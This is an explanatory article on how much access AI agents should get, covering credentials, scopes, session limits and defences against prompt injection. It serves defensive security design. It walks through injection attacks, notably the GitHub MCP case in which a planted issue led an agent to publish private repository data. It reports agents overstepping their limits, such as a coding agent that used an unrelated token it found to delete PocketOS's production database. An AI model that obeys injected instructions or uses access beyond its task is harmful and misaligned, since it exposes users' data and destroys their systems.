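# Narrow or broad access for AI agents: credentials, sessions, filtering and network limits

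## What do the narrow and the broad design each give an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses a tool, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes the task. A tool is any operation the model can call, such as a database query, a shell command or an email service. Designs for controlling what these tools can access range from least-privilege to high-capability. In a least-privilege design, each tool gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. In a high-capability design, the agent has broad and lasting access, typically through one role (a named set of permissions) that all its tools share, so that it can do more kinds of work without being denied access. "Capability" here means breadth of access rather than the model's intelligence, and the same model can run under either design.

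### From a request to a tool call

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund a kettle that arrived broken. The software around the model, called the host or harness, places her message in the model's context (its working memory) with a description of each available tool. The model cannot reach the payment system itself, so it writes a structured request that names the refund tool and gives an order number and an amount. A policy check compares this request with the shop's rules. If the rules permit the refund, the host, or a gateway between the host and the payment service, attaches a credential (a secret or token that proves the holder may act) and sends the request on. The payment service checks the credential, may apply its own limits, and pays. The result returns to the context, and the model picks its next step.

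All of this can happen without any of the shop's staff present. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2024), a common standard for connecting models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them by itself. It also recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a call, but builders can leave this out. They can also leave out the policy check, in which case the credential alone determines what the call can do.

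A valid credential doesn't show that an action was legitimate, because the service that checks it can't tell from it what the person asked for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists four separate parties that may be involved in one call: the person who asked, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential, and the service that receives the request.

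OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, gives the example of an invoice agent that finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that work on the invoices can continue. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, so every component permits the payment. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would probably recognise a new commitment and ask a manager, while conventional software would stop because its rules do not cover the case. The agent may make the payment because it infers that renewal serves its task.

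The guide advises putting each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls, so that the payment service, for instance, enforces the payment threshold. It also advises keeping long-lived credentials out of the agent's context. The model can repeat anything in its context.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The narrow design applies the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) for computers that several people share. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason was to limit damage, because an accident or an error can do harm only through privileges that the program holds. Investigators who suspect misuse also have fewer programs to examine.

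Two of the other principles, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation, make the rule enforceable. Under fail-safe defaults, users start with no access and each rule adds a permission. The alternative is to allow everything except what is listed as forbidden. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred to start with no access because a legitimate user who is wrongly refused will soon complain, whereas normal use may never reveal that an administrator forgot to forbid something. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. It also calls for caution in reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed.

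Another principle on the same list, which builders of strict systems tend to forget, is that protection must be easy to use, or people will apply it wrongly. The 1975 paper presents all eight principles as warnings that a design deserves a second look, rather than as absolute rules.

Least privilege limits how much access a program holds, but it also matters whose access the program is using at a given moment. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and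 let it overwrite the billing records.

The user had no right to touch that file. The compiler did, and in effect lent the right to the user. Hardy put the fault in the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's, with no means of stating which one it was using for which write. Adding rules made things worse: each new permission opened a hole in some program that had been safe, each new restriction broke a legitimate one, and the test for opening a file eventually needed fourteen logical operators. His remedy was to hand the compiler an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The user could then pass along only references that she held herself. (Security engineers call such a reference a "capability", an older and quite different use of the word from the one in "high-capability design".)

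An agent with one broad role is in the compiler's position. A stranger supplies the words and the shop's credential supplies the power.

### Why agents are harder to restrict than programs

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this old rule is hard to apply to agents by comparing them with phone apps. An Android app does a fixed set of things. Its developer picks permissions from a list, the user sees them at installation, and an analyst can read the code to find out whether the app needs them. With an agent, no developer knows the task and there is no fixed code to read. The task comes from the user's request, and the user may follow it with another.

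Their example is an instruction to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work, to say that a job is done. Once the user gives that instruction, the right policy is easy to state: the agent may open issue 745 and write in the comment box, but may not touch anything else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy in advance. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy has to change. The system could wipe the agent's context and derive new permissions from the new request, which is secure but loses whatever the agent had learned. If the system keeps the context, the text from which it derives the new permissions may include something a stranger planted on the issue page.

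A task can also grow as the agent works on it. The agent may discover that issue 745 depends on another issue, and a good summary would cover both. Users want that sort of initiative, but a policy that allows only issue 745 prevents it. Whoever writes the policy in advance therefore has to guess what the task will need. Too tight a policy produces false denials, which are refusals of actions that the task legitimately needed, while too loose a policy produces over-privilege, which is access beyond what the task needs.

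Unpredictability is a strong argument against narrow access for general assistants, but a much weaker one for agents with repetitive jobs. The GitLab agent works in a browser, where almost any request might come next. An agent that handles refunds deals with the same few kinds of request every day, so a careful person could write most of its policy in an afternoon.

### Mistakes and injected instructions

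Excess access can lead to harm in two ways. The simpler one is that the agent makes a mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three incidents involving the company's own coding agent. When a user asked for read-only billing access, the agent tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. When an upload to an internal drive failed, it tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. During one long session, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software in a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check blocked all three. The vendor chose these examples, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen, but they do show that the mistakes occur, and Anthropic mentions no attacker in any of them.

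The other way is prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, as if its user had given them. Willison (2025), who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the model receives the user's instructions and the material to work on as one sequence of text, and cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. An email assistant is an easy target because anyone can send it an email. His example is a friendly note asking the assistant to forward the owner's password-reset messages to another address and then delete them from the inbox.

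In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection on his weblog, Willison says he worries more about injection than about accidents. Unlike accidents, attackers look for gaps in a defence. If a safeguard stops 99% of attacks, an attacker will keep trying until one of the remaining 1% works. Christodorescu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to any plan that relies on the model's own refusals to block attacks. Because those refusals are probabilistic, they want fixed checks outside the model.

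In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) called prompt injection a fundamental, unsolved weakness of all language models. Newer models have since done better in at least one test. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an evaluation it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running with the automated check. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5.83% of attempts in the comparable mode of OpenAI's own coding agent, and in 19.03% with full access. However, the testers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, so none of the models faced an attacker who was adapting to it. Later that month, Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) relayed a claim by the security researcher Johann Rehberger to have an attack on the same Anthropic product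 that works 80% of the time. The Claude results are real progress on those 72 scenarios, but they don't justify granting access as though injection no longer happened.

Narrow access limits the harm from both agent mistakes and malicious input, without having to tell them apart. A refund tool capped at $50 cannot pay more than that, whether the agent has misread a ticket or a fraudster has written one.

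### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination that lets an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent can read private data, it reads content in which an attacker could have planted instructions, and it can send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The ability to send information out is the hardest to spot, because almost any web request can carry data, including one made when an image loads or the user clicks a link.

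Meta turned this into a rule for builders. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: (A) it processes untrustworthy inputs, (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data, (C) it can change state or communicate externally. If a job needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve the agent's actions. For an email assistant, a builder could remove A by letting it read messages only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data. The builder could address C by letting it send only to trusted recipients, or send only drafts that a person has checked.

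Property C in Meta's rule is wider than the outward channel in Willison's trifecta because it also includes changes of state. This matters for an agent that handles money. A fraudulent refund changes state without leaking data, so Meta's rule covers it and the trifecta does not.

Both ideas add something that least privilege can miss when it is applied one tool at a time. A tool that reads orders and a tool that sends email may each be reasonable, but an agent with both can email out the orders. Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven attacks on real products, and they list a violation of least privilege in four and insecure flow of information in most. They chose the cases as illustrations, so the counts are not rates, but the cases suggest that an organisation that trimmed every role and never looked at where data could travel would still have a lot to fix.

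Meta concedes that the Rule of Two also has gaps. Following it is not enough to protect against the agent's own mistakes, and a user can click through a warning without reading it. Meta offers the rule as a supplement to least privilege rather than a replacement.

### One support agent, built two ways

The online shop is the test case for what follows. Its support agent reads tickets, looks up orders, issues refunds and emails customers. The table shows the agent under the narrow and the broad design. The shop and its figures are invented for illustration.

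| | Least-privilege design | High-capability design |
|---|---|---|
| **Credentials** | One role per tool. Order lookup is read-only and covers the ticket's customer. The refund tool pays once per order, up to $50; staff approve anything larger. Email goes only to the ticket's sender. | One role for all four tools, with full rights over orders, payments and mail. |
| **Session length** | Credentials expire after 15 minutes or when the ticket closes. The context starts empty for each ticket. | One key with no expiry date. The context carries over from ticket to ticket all day. |
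| **Results** | Order lookup returns item, price and delivery status. Card details and home address stay out of the context. | Every tool returns the full record. |
| **Paths** | The agent reads the folder of refund rules and reply templates, and writes to one scratch folder. | The agent reads and writes anywhere on the server. |
| **Network** | Three hosts: the order database, the payment provider and the mail service. | Any internet address. |
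| **Records** | One structured entry per call: ticket, tool, arguments, who authorised it, allowed or refused. | Ordinary server logs, all under one account name. |

Suppose a ticket contains a hidden line telling the agent to collect the details of the last hundred customers and email them to an outside address. Under the broad design, the agent has permission to do all of this. Under the narrow design, the model may be fooled just as thoroughly, but the agent can look up only one customer and email only one address. The attacker can get only what an ordinary customer could, such as an undeserved refund of up to $50 on his own order. Read strictly, Meta's rule would forbid even the narrow design, since the agent still reads strangers' text, looks into private records and moves money without a person's approval.

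Or suppose the payment provider is slow to answer and the agent, assuming the refund has failed, sends it three times. The broad role may pay all three, while the narrow role pays only once, rejects the repeats and records why.

The broad agent is more useful when an honest customer has an unusual problem. For example, she may ask about a gift that her brother ordered from his own account, when the parcel's location appears only on the courier's website. The narrow agent cannot open the brother's order or visit the courier's site, so it passes the ticket to a member of staff. The broad agent looks up both and answers in a minute. A shop with many customers like her would need more staff time to get the safety of the narrow design.

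That last case draws builders to broad access. They don't have to predict which permissions a job will need, a prototype works on the first afternoon, and nobody has to approve each action. Willison says he gets enormous value from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, though the risks worry him deeply. According to Anthropic's own figures, a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and users who do see the prompts approve 97% of them.

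The narrow design appeals to people who are accountable for the outcome because it limits the possible loss in advance. It also lets a security team revoke one tool's access while the others keep working, and it leaves a record of who authorised what. OpenAI's guide recommends the narrow design in most respects but cautions, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder, that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools.

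Most deployments fall between the two columns, and their owners are sometimes wrong about where. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of the active command-line users of its coding agent had written their own rule for which shell commands may run without a prompt. For 5% of users the rule allowed any command, and for another 43% it allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which in practice also lets the agent run any command. Anthropic's auto mode is a deliberate compromise. The agent keeps wide access, but a second model reviews its calls and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment.

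A builder can also choose the narrow design for one row of the table and the broad design for another. Meta describes a research assistant that may visit any web address because it holds almost no private data. It also describes an internal coding agent that may change production systems because it reads only text from authors the company trusts.

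## How much should each credential allow?

The shop's narrow design gives each tool its own role. To write a role, a builder has to decide which operations the tool may perform and on which records, which service will accept the credential, and whose authority the credential carries. The refund tool may create refunds only for the order on the open ticket, and it may not read card numbers. If the tools shared one role, the order-lookup tool could also pay refunds, which it never needs to do.

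### Roles, boundaries and scopes

The large cloud platforms have the most developed controls. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a new role has no permissions until policies add them. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, a guidance page for people who build agents, recommends two further limits. The first is a permission boundary, which sets the maximum permissions a role can have. It grants none itself, and a permission outside it has no effect even if someone later adds it to the role. Without a boundary, an agent that can edit policies could give itself more access. The second is a session policy, which the host attaches when it requests temporary credentials for one task. Those credentials allow only what both the role and the session policy allow.

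Call the role's permissions R, the boundary B and the session policy S. Leaving aside permissions attached to the resources themselves, the agent can use at most

R ∩ B ∩ S,

the permissions that appear in all three sets. Adding a set can shrink this result but never enlarge it. If a session policy lists "delete every database" and the role lacks that permission, the line does nothing.

This lets the shop write one role for order lookup and narrow it for each ticket. The role permits reading any order, while the session policy limits access to one customer's orders. The host has to take the customer's number from the ticketing system, not from the model, because a stranger's message could lead the model to supply another customer's number.

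AWS also recommends limiting when and where a permission works, for example by region, time window or source network. A thief elsewhere can do little with a stolen credential that works only from the shop's own network. This restriction doesn't stop an injected instruction, because the hijacked agent makes its calls from inside that network.

Many other services use OAuth, a standard through which a person grants an application limited access to an account without handing over a password. The application requests scopes, the person approves them on a consent screen, and the application receives a token. Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, offers viewer, member and admin scopes, and users choose which projects to share. The requested scope is only a maximum, so an application that asks for admin access on behalf of an ordinary member gets member access, according to Railway's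 *Scopes and User Consent*.

A person can also set the limits when creating a token. GitHub, the code-hosting service, calls such tokens fine-grained. The user chooses which repositories (code projects) the token covers and whether it allows reading or writing.

A token bound to one service names that service as its intended recipient, known as the audience, and other services reject it. Without that check, a malicious tool server could take the token an agent sent it and use it at another service. Binding doesn't limit what the token permits at its own service, so a token that only the payment provider accepts can still authorize payments of any amount.

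### Acting as the user or as itself

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can get permissions. It can act on a user's behalf with permissions the user delegates, or it can have its own identity and role.

Delegation is easy to set up, and it stops the agent from doing anything the user couldn't do herself. But her permissions cover her whole job, and the agent usually needs only a small part of them. A separate identity can have narrower permissions than any employee's, and the company can revoke it without locking out an employee. In security guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, with a named owner and a stated purpose. It warns against sharing one secret among several agents, which slows revocation and hides which agent did what.

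Giving an agent a separate identity creates a risk when it serves many people, because it needs enough access for all of them. It might fetch a file for an intern that only the finance director should see, which is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. AWS addresses this by sending the user's identity with each call, so the receiving service can check both the user's permissions and the agent's.

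Microsoft finds that teams often don't decide which arrangement they are using. After an incident, their logs may record which tool ran but not who authorised it or under what role.

The shop's customers have no accounts in its order database, so the support agent can't use a customer's identity there and needs its own. The customer number in the session policy limits the agent's access, as a user's permissions otherwise would.

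### Forty tools or two

GitHub's official MCP server lets a model use GitHub's operations as tools. Suppose a user connects a coding assistant to it with a classic personal access token, GitHub's older and less fine-grained type, and gives the token the "repo" scope. Parkinson and colleagues count about 40 tools that this makes available to the assistant, including 16 that can make changes. The tools work in any repository the user can access. If she asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs just two read-only tools on that repository.

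In their illustrative example, the user has 50 repositories. If every tool worked on every repository, the classic token would allow 40 × 50 = 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, including 800 that allow writing, but the task needs only two. This is a rough estimate, because not every tool acts on a repository. Cutting the tools from 40 to two reduces the access twentyfold, and cutting the repositories from 50 to one reduces it fiftyfold.

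In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), the security company Invariant Labs showed what an attacker could do with that excess. Its researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pac-Man game. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue on a public repository, so they filed one that posed as a complaint that the project's author deserved more recognition. The issue, which Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, asked the reader to go through the README files (project descriptions) of all the author's repositories and write a chapter about the author.

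Posing as an unsuspecting user, the researchers then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's desktop application, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, opened the private repositories, and published information from them in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America, and the user's salary. By default the application asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

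*Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, explains that the agent could reach the private repositories because it used the user's account. The server had no bug for GitHub to patch.

Parkinson and colleagues point out that a fine-grained token with read access to the one public repository would have prevented the attack. GitHub would have refused both the private reads and the pull request. Refusing the private reads is more valuable. If the token had also allowed writing to that repository, the agent could have opened a pull request but would have had nothing private to put in it. A token with read-only access to every repository would still have let the private text into the context, and an email tool could then have sent it out.

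A token this narrow soon blocks ordinary requests. The user may next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and then to work on another repository. Invariant Labs also says that token permissions are often too rigid for agents, and proposes a rule, enforced outside the token, that limits the agent to one repository per session. The company sells software that enforces such rules. This rule would have stopped the attack while letting the user choose a different repository for each session, but it also blocks a legitimate request to copy a fix from one project to another.

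### The PocketOS deletion

The attack on GitHub was a demonstration, but in April 2026 a coding agent deleted a real company's production database with no attacker involved. The company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental firms use to manage their bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

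On Friday 24 April, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of its system. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the agent used it to delete the volume with a single request to Railway. The volume turned out to hold the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

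The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

When he asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this as a confession. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a sceptical review on a site that collects stories of software disasters, replies that a model asked to explain itself produces plausible text from whatever is in its context. That is right, and the token and the request are enough to explain the data loss without the confession.

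The two companies disagreed about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root", meaning that each had an administrator's full power. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, listing four levels of access: a token for the whole account, one for a single workspace, one for a single project and environment, and OAuth for outside applications. PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. He wrote that the right scope existed, but Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and the easiest option gave too much access.

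Each side was partly right. Crane was wrong to say that tokens could not be limited to one environment, since Railway's *Public API Reference*, in a copy from August 2025, already describes tokens with that limit. But he was right that they could not be limited to particular operations. The Daily WTF's reviewer created one of these tokens and found no way to restrict what it could do inside its environment, so a token for changing domains in production could also delete production storage. The narrowest token available would have saved PocketOS's database only if the domains were in a different environment.

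Two threads on Railway's support forum suggest why customers ended up with broad tokens. In *Token for GitHub Action*, martin-carlsson asked which token an automated job should use, and a reply recommended one for the whole user account instead of a project token. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a similar reply said that a workspace token wasn't enough for jjao's task, and jjao admitted not having known that the two kinds differed. Both threads predate the incident, and both users were advised to use more access, but two threads can't show how common this was. When Railway (2026) announced its OAuth login in January 2026, it described users who copied a token into another platform and hoped they had the permissions right.

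For more than thirty hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had found the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported an apparently full restoration. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and the old deletion route had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

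On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the API now take effect after 48 hours, as deletions in its dashboard already did. The company also delayed the deletion of backups. These changes make the mistake reversible but leave the token as powerful as before. Abdelwahab promised to revisit how users create tokens, and Railway now tells agents to choose the narrowest token that does the job. Railway's *Public API* still lists account, workspace and project tokens, whose types limit where they work but not what they may do there.

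Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which lets the user log in through a browser and pick the projects to share, without leaving a token on disk. He claims that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but an agent with a shell can still use any other token it finds on the same machine.

The Daily WTF also blames PocketOS, for leaving a powerful token in plain text and for relying on one company for both its hosting and its recent backups. It doubts Crane's demand that an API should ask for confirmation before destroying anything, because most cloud providers treat a valid credential as proof that the caller intended the action. That convention suits agents much less well than it suited engineers who typed their own commands.

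Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause the system to do, including through any credential within its reach. By that definition, the PocketOS agent had authority over production before it began its job, although nobody had given it any. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point argues that every agent needs its own account with minimal permissions. That is good advice, but it would not have saved PocketOS as long as the agent could read the file containing the old token.

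### How common is excess access?

Over-privilege is much older than AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that build and test code automatically) were over-privileged. They also cite a 2023 Microsoft report in which cloud identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. Both figures are now dated, and neither concerns AI agents. Some of the unused 99% may still have been needed, because some permissions exist for emergencies.

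An agent that borrows an identity may inherit its excess permissions. Parkinson and colleagues note that these tend to remain in place because the people who hold them never use most of them. An agent looking for a way around an obstacle may well try them.

*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2025) gives an early large-scale count of what agents' tools can do. The researchers scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP servers from a public marketplace for calls to sensitive functions. They found network calls in 1,438 servers (56%), calls that start programs or otherwise control the system in 1,237 (48%), file access in 613 (24%), and low-level memory access in 25 (1%). These servers often run on the user's own computer with all of the user's rights, and without the permission checks that a phone applies to its apps.

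This measures how much power the servers have, but not whether it is excessive. A server that searches the web has to use the network, and the scan can't tell necessary use from needless use. Li and colleagues also report that the least popular projects, those with at most ten stars on GitHub, account for 1,837 of the calls they found. That could mean that obscure servers are more carelessly built, or only that most servers are obscure. The individual cases they describe are better evidence of excess. One blog-publishing server, for example, could run system commands and copy files without restriction.

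Agents may also choose a tool with more access than they need when a narrower one is available. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2026 test with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, even though one with fewer privileges would have been enough. A builder who adds a read-only tool but leaves the administrator's tool available therefore can't count on the agent to choose the safer one. None of these figures measures how much of their access deployed agents need.

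### What per-tool roles cost

With separate roles for testing and live use, the shop's four tools need eight roles. Ten such agents would need eighty, and each role may need attention when a service changes its API or the agent's job changes. AWS offers a program that drafts policies from logs of what a role has done, and advises a quarterly review to remove unused permissions. Drafting from logs saves a lot of work, but the logs cover only past activity. If the shop has never had to correct a refund at the end of the tax year, the draft will omit that permission and the agent will be wrongly denied when it first needs it. The draft will also preserve access to any records the agent has been reading but shouldn't have been.

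Some tools can share a role with little risk, such as two read-only tools that query the same product catalogue. Microsoft advises building each role around the smallest meaningful unit of work and separating roles that read from roles that write. A small team could start with that separation and keep test credentials out of production, then refine the rest.

Some services can't issue a narrow enough credential, as PocketOS's token showed. The usual workaround is a gateway that holds the broad credential and exposes only a few operations to the agent. For example, if the shop's payment provider can't issue a token that limits refunds to $50 per order, the refund tool's code has to enforce the cap, and the agent never has access to the token.

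This protects against the agent but requires more trust in the gateway, where a bug could now misuse the full powers of the payment account. AWS's gateway for agents runs under a single role, which must include every permission that any service behind it needs. The builder then has to narrow access for each service separately. Parkinson and colleagues go further and treat every tool server as a potential adversary, because it can use the full scope of any credential it holds.

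### Permissions that combine

Roles that are reasonable for each tool can together give an agent too much access, as when one agent can both look up orders and send email. Microsoft therefore advises companies to analyse permissions in aggregate as well as role by role.

Parkinson and colleagues propose to build such an analysis into the component that issues credentials. An agent starts with a small baseline, and any access beyond it costs units from a budget for every minute that the agent holds it. In their illustration, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. A multiplier then rises as the session approaches the combination that Meta's Rule of Two forbids, namely untrusted input, private data and an outward or state-changing channel. If φ is the fraction of those three properties that the session has acquired, the multiplier is

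s = 1 / (1 − φ).

One property gives 1.5 and two give 3. The issuer refuses the third at any price.

Suppose the agent has read public issues, which are untrusted, and must now fix the build of a public repository. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because writing to a public repository also lets the agent send data out. The agent can see these rates before it acts, so it has a reason to read first and request write access only once it has identified the change it needs to make.

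Parkinson and colleagues also simulated the GitHub attack under this scheme. The hijacked agent gained access to eight private repositories before it ran out of budget, but the issuer refused the pull request that would have published their contents. Starting a helper agent would not have got around the refusal, since helpers inherit the properties of the session that created them. The simulation used invented parameters and no real model, and it is an open question whether real models would pay attention to the prices. The scheme also blocks some honest work, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner explicitly makes an exception or a trusted step cleans the code first.

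Agents can influence one another through shared resources even if nobody designed them to work together. Suppose the shop adds a triage agent, which reads incoming email and writes a note on each ticket. A finance agent reads those notes and the shop's bank records. Even though the triage agent can't access the bank and the finance agent never reads incoming email, an instruction in a stranger's email can reach the finance agent through a note.

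*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) offers a way to find such pairs before anything goes wrong. In a diagram with agents as points, an arrow can run from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads. If two agents can message each other directly, arrows can run both ways, because a reply can carry an injected instruction as easily as a request can.

Parisel keeps an arrow only if the pair spans enough of the organisation, so that the map stays manageable. The organisation forms a tree, with the whole at depth 0, departments at depth 1, and so on. The distance between two resources is 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. This is 1/2 for resources in different departments and 1/8 for resources that share a department but nothing smaller. The distance is then multiplied by a number between 1 and 2 to account for how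 sensitive the resources are. The score for two agents linked by a shared resource is the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read.

A threshold of 0.3 keeps the arrow for every linked pair that spans two departments, since these score at least 0.5, and removes it for pairs whose resources all belong to one department, which score at most 0.25. The triage agent writes notes in the support department and the finance agent reads bank records in the finance department, so their arrow stays, and a reviewer would know to put a check on the notes.

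Parisel also covers agents that approve requests. An agent might have no access to payroll but decide which other agents get it. A reviewer who checked its permissions one by one would find nothing about payroll and approve the agent.

Parisel acknowledges that an arrow marks a possible influence and doesn't prove that any data has moved. He demonstrates the method on an illustrative company, so it isn't yet known how many false alarms it would produce at a real one. Where dozens of agents share a ticket queue or a chat channel, almost every pair would be linked, and the result would depend largely on the threshold the security team chose.

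## How long should access last?

The shop's narrow support agent has two time limits. Its credential session, the period during which an issued credential works, ends after 15 minutes or when the ticket closes. The agent also starts each ticket with an empty context, which limits its context session, the period during which it keeps what it has read in working memory. A builder has to set both limits, because data fetched with a token can stay in the context after the token expires.

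### Expired access, remembered data

Suppose the shop sets only the first limit and lets the context run all day. At 10:00 the agent looks up a customer's order with a credential that expires at 10:15. At 10:40 a stranger writes in and asks the agent to repeat the last delivery address it saw. The agent can no longer look up that customer in the order database, but the address is still in its context, and the mail credential for the stranger's ticket lets the agent send it to him.

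For this reason, Parkinson and colleagues define a session by the context rather than the credential. Once an agent has read private data, their scheme counts the session as holding private data until the host discards the context, even if the access ended long before. Only an owner who starts a task can open a new session, so the agent can't reset this status by requesting one. The host also has to discard saved notes and caches. Otherwise, the agent could write a private address to a file that its next session reads, and that session would hold private data without being counted as holding it.

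*The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's proposal on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, would remove access when the agent reads something sensitive. In its example, an agent has ten minutes each night to fetch a settlement report from a payment processor, compare it with two ledgers and post a summary to the finance team. At the start, it may also contact the processor's support desk. When the report arrives, the host keeps it from the model until every component has closed the routes to the processor and its support desk. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, and when the agent tries to do this, the host refuses.

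An agent with a legitimate reason to contact support at that point would need a newly authorised task, and the restriction would also apply to that task if it received any protected data. Silverlock expects coarse rules like this to block some harmless work.

### Issuing and renewing temporary credentials

An API key with no expiry date works until someone cancels it, while a temporary credential expires at a time set when it is issued. On AWS, the host sends the Security Token Service (STS) a request to assume a role for a stated number of seconds. STS checks that the host may assume that role and returns a set of credentials, which the host uses for the tool's calls. When they expire, the host requests new ones.

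OAuth usually uses two tokens. The application sends the access token with every request. It sends the refresh token, which lasts much longer, only to the issuer, to get a new access token. After the user logs in once, the application can renew its access without her.

The lifetimes below come from the providers' documentation: AWS's *Methods to assume a role* and *durationSeconds*; GitHub's pages, including *Refreshing user access tokens* (written for the edition that companies host themselves); and Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* and *Refresh tokens*. Entra is Microsoft's login service.

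| Credential | Default lifetime | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| AWS role credentials | 1 hour | Minimum 15 minutes. The owner sets each role's maximum, between 1 and 12 hours. |
| AWS role credentials obtained through another role | 1 hour | Maximum 1 hour |
| AWS session credentials for an individual user | 12 hours | 15 minutes to 36 hours |
| GitHub App installation token | 1 hour | Fixed |
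| GitHub App user access token | 8 hours | The app's owner can switch expiry off. |
| GitHub App refresh token | 6 months | Works once, then GitHub issues a new one. |
| Microsoft Entra access token | 1 hour | Up to 28 hours where the service receives revocation events |
| Microsoft Entra refresh token | 90 days | 24 hours for some browser applications |

AWS recommends that agents use sessions of 15 to 60 minutes and get stronger permissions only for the operation that needs them. A GitHub App is an application that an owner installs on chosen repositories, and its host can request an installation token limited to some of those repositories and some of the app's permissions. An agent that summarises one repository's issues could therefore use a read-only token for that repository that lasts an hour.

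These numbers limit how long a single credential lasts, but an agent whose host keeps renewing hourly tokens for a year has standing access for that year. AWS's computing services replace expiring credentials automatically, and GitHub's software library does the same for installation tokens. Microsoft issues a new refresh token at every use and doesn't cancel the old one.

Expiry still reduces the value of a stolen credential. If a thief copies a credential at a random moment, the credential has on average half its lifetime left, which is seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute credential and 45 days for a 90-day one.

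### Why revocation takes time

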